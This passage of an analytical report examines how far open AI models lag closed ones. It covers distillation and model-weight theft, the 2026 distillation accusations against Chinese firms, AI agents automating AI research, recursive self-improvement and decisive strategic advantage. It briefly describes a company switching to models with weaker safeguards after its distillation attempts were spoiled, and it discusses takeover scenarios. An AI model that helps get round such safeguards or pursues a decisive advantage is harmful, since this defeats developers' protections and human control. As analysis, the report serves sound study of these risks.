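| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General test scores | 93 days |

The estimates differ partly because they use different rules to measure the lag. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model and looks for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This rule favors open models because a noisy test makes it harder to tell two models apart. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag for 2026 rose from four months to six. DeepSeek's own paper put V4 three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, while CAISI put it eight months behind.

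A lag in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. Mozilla used data from METR, a research organization that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Closed models handled tasks 1.74 times as long as open models did. Mozilla estimates that closed models double that length every 5.5 months, which makes the lag 4.4 months. If they doubled it every four months, the same gap in ability would be a lag of 3.2 months.

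The lag between closed and open models has varied considerably. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the first highly capable open one appeared four months later, though it did not fully catch up. GPT-4 owed much to its scale, while reasoning was largely a new method that others could apply to models they already had. This pattern is consistent with insights spreading faster than the ability to carry out very large training runs, but two cases are thin evidence, and the chip shortage in 2023 may also have slowed efforts to match GPT-4.

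Lags between individual companies show more about the effect of compute. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI in August 2025. Google passed that score in November with Gemini 3 Pro. Meta's Muse Spark and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 both passed it in April 2026, about eight months after GPT-5. Meta has far more chips than Moonshot, and its model scored higher, at 155.1 against 151.6, but Meta did not reach GPT-5's level appreciably sooner. Raschka's figures show a similar pattern. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, while the best American open model, from Amazon, was 177 days behind. Amazon is one of the largest owners of data centres in the world, though it may not have put much of that compute into this model.

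### Reliability in long work

Published estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones mostly measure how long they take to match test scores, which is an easier standard than dependable operation. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's estimate that the average gap on leading tests was close to zero in early 2025. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the open model behind that result, for economically valuable work. They think the open models of mid-2026, by contrast, can do many of the coding jobs that customers pay Anthropic to do.

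Errors compound in long tasks, as in Kremer's formula. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and cannot recover from mistakes completes a 32-step task 72 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for a model that gets each step right 97 percent of the time.

In AISI's cyber tests, open models lagged further behind closed models on long tasks than on short ones. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also gave it a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished level with a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it plans poorly or because one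 step is too hard. AISI also did little to draw out the open models' best performance.

All these lags measure the age of the closed models that an open model can match today, so they don't show how long followers will need to match the newest ones. AISI saw unusually large jumps in cyber ability in two closed models in April 2026, and warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat them. According to The Decoder, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 later that year and found it the strongest open model on offensive cyber tasks, but well behind the leading American models.

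The true lead may also be longer because leads are measured from release dates, and Epoch AI points out that leading companies do not always release their most capable models. If a leader uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a follower releases its own as soon as it is ready, the true gap is three months longer than the gap between their release dates.

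## Copying the finished model instead of the capability

Release dates also matter to followers because once a model is on sale, rivals can collect its answers and train their own models on them. If the model's weights get out, rivals can run the model itself without the skill that went into producing it. Submarines offer no such shortcut, because a rival still has to build one.

### Stolen drawings and stolen weights

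China had about 50 terabytes of stolen data on American stealth fighters but still had to learn to make the aircraft and their engines. By contrast, a copy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, works as soon as someone loads it onto suitable chips. Its 671 billion weights fill about 0.7 terabytes at one byte each.

Anyone can download R1, so it is a fair guide to what a thief would get from a closed developer. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) lists the few commands needed to download the weights, convert them and run them on 16 Nvidia chips. DeepSeek trained V3, the model it turned into R1, on 2,048 chips, so running one copy takes less than 1 percent as many. Building another fighter takes a new set of parts and months in a factory, but running another copy of R1 takes only 16 more chips.

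For that one model, theft would cut the lag in performance to almost nothing. Running it dependably would take longer to achieve, because serving millions of customers requires far more chips and software that spreads requests among them. R1 comes with a program for running it, but a thief who had only the weights of a closed model would have to write one without help from the model's designers. Even Kimi K3, which Moonshot gave away, needed work by Moonshot's engineers before free software could run it properly.

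Weights also leave out most of what a developer needs for its next model, including the training text, the results of failed experiments and the reasons for each choice. A thief could still give the stolen model more post-training, which makes weights more useful than a captured aircraft. But the copy would soon fall behind, and to catch up the thief would have to steal newer weights or learn to train models. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. If that continues, the newest models a year after the theft will complete tasks about 4.5 times as long.

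### How distillation works

Distillation requires access only to a model's answers. A follower chooses questions that call for the skill it wants, such as programming problems, and sends them to a stronger model, the *teacher*. It saves the answers, with the reasoning if the teacher reveals it, and throws out those that fail a check, such as programs that do not run. Then it trains its own model, the *student*, to reproduce the rest. Training reduces the penalty

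L = −ln p(y₁) − ln p(y₂) − … − ln p(yₙ)

where y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer and p is the probability the student gave each one after seeing the question and the tokens before it. A token to which the student gave a 10 percent chance adds 2.3 to the penalty, and one to which it gave 90 percent adds only 0.1.

The student therefore gets a correction at every token. In reinforcement learning, it gets one score for a whole attempt, which may run to thousands of tokens. A weak model may also rarely succeed. DeepSeek's method makes 16 attempts at each question and rewards those that beat the group's average. If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem, all 16 attempts fail 85 percent of the time, and the model learns nothing about how to get the right answer.

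Epoch AI points out that distillation, strictly speaking, means training on all the probabilities the teacher model gives to possible next tokens. A customer normally sees only the finished text, but someone with the weights could compute the probabilities too.

### What R1's students learned

Guo and colleagues used R1 to generate 800,000 examples, then trained six smaller models on them without reinforcement learning. Four of these models came from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. For comparison, they trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt.

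| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | General mathematics (MATH-500) | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
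| Qwen with reinforcement learning only, 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

On every test, the distilled model beat a model of the same size that had learned by trial and error, and in competition mathematics it led by more than 25 points. The smallest distilled model beat GPT-4o in mathematics but did much worse in science and programming, so a high score on one test can be very misleading about how much a model has copied.

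The students also began with a great deal of knowledge from pretraining that Alibaba and Meta had paid for. Epoch AI estimates that R1's examples total about 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 3,700 times as many. Distillation on this scale adds skills to an already pretrained model.

All the students in the table scored below their teacher, but students don't always have to. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the competition problems on an average attempt, but when it tried each problem 64 times, it solved 90 percent of them at least once. A follower that kept only the correct answers could train on better work than R1 usually produces. This works only where someone can check the answers. Guo and colleagues think going further may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

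Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a follower reach broadly similar performance with several times less compute. The R1 results imply a severalfold reduction for the science test but a more than hundredfold reduction for general mathematics. Because Epoch AI therefore didn't want to rely on individual tests, it also looked at Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction there.

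### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which it does not sell access to in China. Anthropic said the three had targeted coding, tool use and reasoning over long tasks. It extended the accusation to seven Chinese companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

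| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
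| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |

The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

None of the first three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations. The Chinese Embassy in Washington has denied such accusations, according to TechRadar. In July talks with American officials, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*.

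Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims and uses them to argue for export controls on chips. It has published little that an outsider could check. Three American agencies, including the FBI, made similar accusations in September against six companies, five of which Anthropic had named, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). This makes the claims more credible, though the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the American developers.

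The number of exchanges does not measure how much a company learned from them. At 10,000 tokens each, a figure Epoch AI takes from Nathan Lambert, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to 130 billion tokens, more than thirty times as many as it took to train the models distilled from R1. DeepSeek's 150,000 would come to 1.5 billion, and in some of them Claude was only grading answers. The February figures are good reason to think MiniMax gained a lot, but they explain little of DeepSeek's success. DeepSeek's July figure is large enough to matter for its later models.

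American companies learn from Chinese models too. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. Moonshot gives Kimi K2.5 away, so companies can learn from it without using false accounts.

### When the leader withholds its model

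A follower that distils a leader's model depends on the leader to keep selling good answers. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax reacted quickly, but it could not start distilling the new model until Anthropic had released it.

Suppose a follower needs three months to collect answers from a leader's model, train a student on them and release it. The student can appear three months after the leader finishes its model if the leader releases it immediately, but nine months after if the leader first keeps it private for six. Withholding a model therefore hides the true gap and also delays any rival that needs the model as a teacher.

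Some evidence suggests that restrictions work. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, two models it does not offer to the general public. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of Fable, a model anyone can buy, but Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. A follower needs only one capable model to distil, so a single developer's restrictions may achieve little if a competitor sells something nearly as good. Restrictions also reduce the leader's sales, which help pay for its chips.

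Even with full access to a model, a follower has to do more than collect its answers. Epoch AI argues that models that carry out long tasks, such as building software, generally have to learn from their own trial and error. The follower therefore needs practice tasks, reliable scoring and a cluster that can run large-scale reinforcement learning. Putting these in place requires much of the integration capability that copying answers seems to make unnecessary.

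Two companies can therefore be equally close to the leader and have very different prospects. Suppose both are four months behind with the same test scores, but one depends on distillation and the other could have trained its model without the leader's answers. If the leader stopped selling its models, the independent company might stay about four months behind. The company that depends on distillation would fall further behind each month until it learned to make its own progress, and it has little chance of overtaking a leader whose work it needs.

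### Learning by copying warships

Japan's experience building warships is the best historical reason to expect copiers to become competitors. In 1905, when most of its fleet was still British-made, Japan began building its first home-built battleship, using many imported parts. It later ordered the battlecruiser *Kongō* from the Vickers yard at Barrow, and Japanese engineers went there to study the work. *Kongō* entered service in 1913, and Japanese yards completed three sister ships by 1915. That year the navy also commissioned *Fusō*, a battleship of Japanese design. In 1920 the Japanese-designed *Nagato* became the first battleship in service with 16-inch guns.

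Building *Kongō*'s sister ships gave Japanese yards practice in cutting armour, installing turbines and finding out why parts did not fit, which buying *Kongō* alone would not have provided. The yards applied this practice to Japan's own designs. Vickers cooperated because Japan was a paying customer and an ally of Britain. Copying does not always lead to mastery, though, as Japan's later F-2 fighter showed.

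A company that only runs another developer's weights learns to operate the model, which is useful but is a different skill from training one. A team that distills into an existing Qwen model learns to clean data, fine-tune and test. Only a company that pretrains its own base model practices the whole process, and it can do that whether or not it also uses a rival's answers. Followers may therefore learn more from developers' published methods than from Claude's answers, much as Japanese engineers learned more from watching Vickers build ships than from receiving a finished one.

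Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, to help train a Qwen model. In 2024, they warned that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026).

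So far the leading Chinese companies look more like Japan's shipbuilders than that warning implies. DeepSeek and Moonshot pretrain their own very large models, and both have published methods that other developers use. Z.ai's heavy spending on experiments would make little sense if it only copied, although part of that money may go into preparing copied data. It is harder to know whether copying helped these companies build their skills or they already had them. According to Anthropic, some of them have also used Claude to help build their training systems, which could teach their engineers a great deal or leave them with less practice.

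Models that the public cannot use, such as Mythos 5, offer a test of how much Chinese companies depend on copying. If the companies match these models in the usual four to eight months without access to their answers, they have much of the capability they need. A much longer lag would suggest that earlier lags were short partly because of copying. It would not prove this, because a shortage of chips would also lengthen the lag, and the United States announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips in November 2026.

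## What happens to the lead when AI does the engineering

A rival that cannot get answers from a leader's newest model may still be able to rent a slightly older one to do engineering work. AI *agents*, models that can run programs and work for hours with little supervision, now write code, launch experiments and repair failed training jobs at the leading laboratories. A shipyard could get that kind of skill only by employing people and keeping them in practice. If a newcomer can rent it by the hour, much of the leader's experience stops being an advantage, and followers should lag by less time.

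The leader has the same agents, though, and has them first. It can use its best model to build the next one for months before selling access to it, or never sell access at all. Each model would then help build one that is better at engineering than any model rivals can rent, and rivals should fall further behind.

### Who can rent what

Almost every laboratory can get some kind of AI engineer, if only by downloading an open-weight model. So the leader's advantage depends on how far its internal models are ahead of what everyone else can use.

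That distance may be growing. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) relays an Axios report that both companies have unreleased models far more capable than anything they have shipped, and that their staff disagree about whether to keep future models for internal use only. Axios based its report on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Outsiders cannot check how much better the unreleased models are.

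A leader may also be unable to use its best model freely. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models, so the company's research as a whole fell by less, but the restrictions delayed work on its strongest model.

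The effect of agents also depends on whether a laboratory is short of people or chips. If experienced engineers are the bottleneck, agents help a follower most, because it has the fewest. If chips are the bottleneck, agents at a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute will have to wait to run experiments. Running the agents also takes chips. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. For a hundred researchers working 250 days a year, that comes to $15 million at the lower rate and $175 million at the higher. MiniMax's $141 million a year for all research compute would cover the lower amount but not the higher.

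### What the developers report

The most detailed claims come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged, or accepted into its main codebase, in May 2026. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

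Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The comparison between models is informative, but Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how slow the starting code is. Nobody could speed up a well-tuned frontier training run nearly as much. The chips that trained Llama 3 were already doing useful arithmetic at 38 to 43 percent of their maximum speed, so even perfect code could have run the same calculation at most 2.6 times as fast.

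In September Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale Epoch AI devised, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). "Leads" means AL4, at which the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents, so the results depend on how it classified them. The 26 percent figure is also hard to convert into a gain in speed, since the tasks Claude leads may well be the easier ones.

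OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the agents' output.

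### Loud faults and quiet ones

Reports of AI repairing systems are the most relevant ones for a laboratory that wants to rent integration capability. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a short description of the problem and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

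OpenAI has noticed the same change in its internal technical support. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments would not run. Attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them. A new laboratory lacks staff who have seen these faults before, so a model that can provide the same help is worth more to it than to OpenAI.

Crashes, however, are easy to notice, and it is easy to tell when they have stopped. Finding a subtle fault, like the bug in GPT-4.5, takes judgement about which oddities to pursue. Anthropic has some evidence about this kind of judgement from 129 moments in real research sessions, some of them about training runs that kept crashing, when the researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed its models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended,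 rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64 percent of the time. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time. An agent like this could be useful to a beginner as a second opinion, but it could be a poor replacement for an expert.

### Giving agents the whole project

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two complete research projects. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 for the model and further money for chips. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

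The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, they traced the crashes to a missing system folder. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix.

Both papers were still clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave them up too soon. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Automatic reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

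A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading an AI's work. Kirgis and colleagues also admit that nobody knows how much of frontier development needs this kind of open-ended research. Much of it may consist of improving a metric that someone has already chosen, and agents are far better at that. In one experiment the researchers list, agents beat the human speed record for training a small language model.

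Anthropic reports success on a more open problem, how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. In a week, two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of AI agents closed 97 percent, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Engineers had the same difficulty scaling up the Muon optimizer.

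No agent carried out a frontier training run from start to finish in any of the experiments that Kirgis and colleagues list. The closest case is OpenAI's claim in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page document on the model's abilities and risks does not mention this. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026) that years of attempts to use models to train and improve new ones had brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps.

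### Why the whole laboratory speeds up less

Agents can make part of the work very fast without doing the same for the whole. If they speed up a share p of a project by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, the project as a whole goes faster by

S = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a process that is not sped up limits how much faster the whole can go. In March 2026, 130 of Anthropic's research staff estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was four times as much. If AI made 60 percent of the work four times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go 1.8 times as fast. Even if agents did that 60 percent instantly, the whole would go only 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

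The company's own overall estimate is close to this. Its August 2026 risk report describes research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Staff surveys are a weak basis for such estimates. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that its survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions too coarse. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it. A leader could therefore extend its lead without fully automating its research.

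Outside tests may exaggerate how quickly agents are improving at real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's measure of task length with data OpenAI and Google have released about how their staff use AI. Agents inside these companies complete much shorter tasks than the benchmark suggests. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that agents complete with 80 percent success also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Anthropic has not published data detailed enough for the same comparison.

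### When faster research pays for itself

A leader could keep pulling away without buying more chips or hiring more people only if each improvement made the next one come sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this would happen. Their basic condition is

a + b · c > 1

Each letter is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 percent. The direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of further improvement is a. In most industries it is well below 1, because people find the easy ideas first. The effect of more capable AI on the rate of improvement is b, and the effect of better algorithms on the AI's capability is c. Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5. Then a + bc is 0.8, so growth slows down unless somebody adds people or chips. If AI became twice as useful in research,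 b would be 1.6 and the sum would be 1.2, so progress would accelerate by itself.

The condition is hard to quantify. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent, and that the increase has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, research would become 2.4 times as productive at the 9 percent rate, compared with 4 times at 15 percent. The 9 percent figure relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it has the weaknesses that METR found in Anthropic's survey. It also seems to be rising, and they do not rule out that it will reach 15 percent soon.

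Below the threshold, a leader that wants to keep accelerating needs more chips and people, which rich rivals can also buy. A company above it could pull away from competitors with equal resources, but this might not last because any of the three elasticities can fall, for example when agents run out of chips for experiments or the remaining problems need people. The leader would then slow down while its rivals were still speeding up, and they could narrow the gap.

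Full automation does not guarantee acceleration either. In these models, progress could still slow down even if AI did all the research, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. AI could also get better rapidly at narrow jobs, such as making training code efficient, but much more slowly at work the rest of the economy would pay for.

### What four months are worth

A lag of a few months sounds harmless, and for most technologies it would be. But if capability doubles every D months, a rival that is L months behind is behind by a factor of

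2^(L/D)

If capability doubles every four months, a four-month lag means a capability gap of a factor of 2. If capability doubled every month, the same lag would mean a factor of 16. If Naam is right that progress on real work is slower than the benchmarks suggest, and the true doubling time is eight months, the factor is only 1.4.

The formula needs a measure of capability that can meaningfully double. Task length is the usual choice, but a model that completes tasks 16 times as long is not necessarily 16 times as useful or dangerous. Further improvement may also stop mattering, as with submarine quieting. Above all, the formula assumes that the lag in months stays the same when progress speeds up, which depends on whether the rival speeds up too.

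Suppose a leader is four months ahead of a rival, and both have been doubling their capability every four months. The leader then starts doubling every month. The table shows where they stand eight months later.

| What the rival does | Leader's advantage | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up at the same time | 2 times | 1 month |
| Speeds up four months later | 16 times | 4 months |
| Keeps its old pace | 128 times | 7 months |

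In the first row, rivals can rent agents as good as the leader's. Their lag falls to a month, but the gap in capability does not shrink. In the second row, the rival gets the same agents only once it reaches the point where the leader began to accelerate. Judged by the lag alone, this situation would look stable, even though the leader's advantage had grown eightfold. The third row is less likely while good open-weight models exist, but a shortage of chips could bring a rival closer to it.

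### Whether a small lead could become decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether the first project to build an AI far more capable than people could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough to take control of the world. His answer depended on the length of the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks and the closest rivals are months apart, the first project will finish it before the second begins. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it at the same time, and none is likely to get that far ahead. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible for a takeoff of months or a few years.

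Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in a 2019 essay, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that this should not comfort people who expect a gradual takeoff, as it had many of them. The leader's advantage in a conflict depends on how much better its technology is, and a lead of the same number of months contains more technology when progress is faster. If progress were ten times as fast during a takeoff lasting several years, a one-year lead would be worth as much as a ten-year lead is now. The leader would also have a strong reason to keep its discoveries to itself and use them instead of selling them. Kokotajlo expects something like the second row of the table.

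The economist Robin Hanson has argued since at least 2008, when he debated the question with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that such an advantage is very unlikely to end up with one project. Most innovation consists of many small improvements, which people make in different places and then sell, copy or carry to their next job. A single company gets most of its tools from the rest of the economy, so to leave everyone behind it would have to improve those tools faster than the rest of the world combined. On this view, the first row is the normal case, and everyone gets faster at nearly the same time.

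The record of AI so far mostly supports Hanson. Methods such as DeepSeek's 8-bit training soon became free software, and dozens of companies can rent models that write good code. AI is also speeding up development at more than one company. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster, according to *2027* in the newsletter The Random Archivist.

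But Hanson's argument depends on improvements getting out, and that could change. Engineers take ideas with them when they join a competitor, which a company's AI agents never do. If agents inside a few companies made most of the improvements, and those companies stopped selling their best models, rivals would have fewer ways to learn. They could still steal the weights, which would give them the leader's best product and the ability to run its best engineering agent themselves. A leader that relied on its agents for its skill would lose more from such a theft than a shipyard did from losing its drawings.

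Even a large gap in capability is useful only if it lasts long enough to exploit. Better software cannot build a fleet of submarines in four months, and Anthropic expects factories, clinical trials and elections to keep setting the pace of change for most people. Attacks on computer networks need no factory and can be over in days. A four-month lead would therefore be most dangerous in cyberwarfare, or wherever a government already had weapons and equipment that better software could direct.
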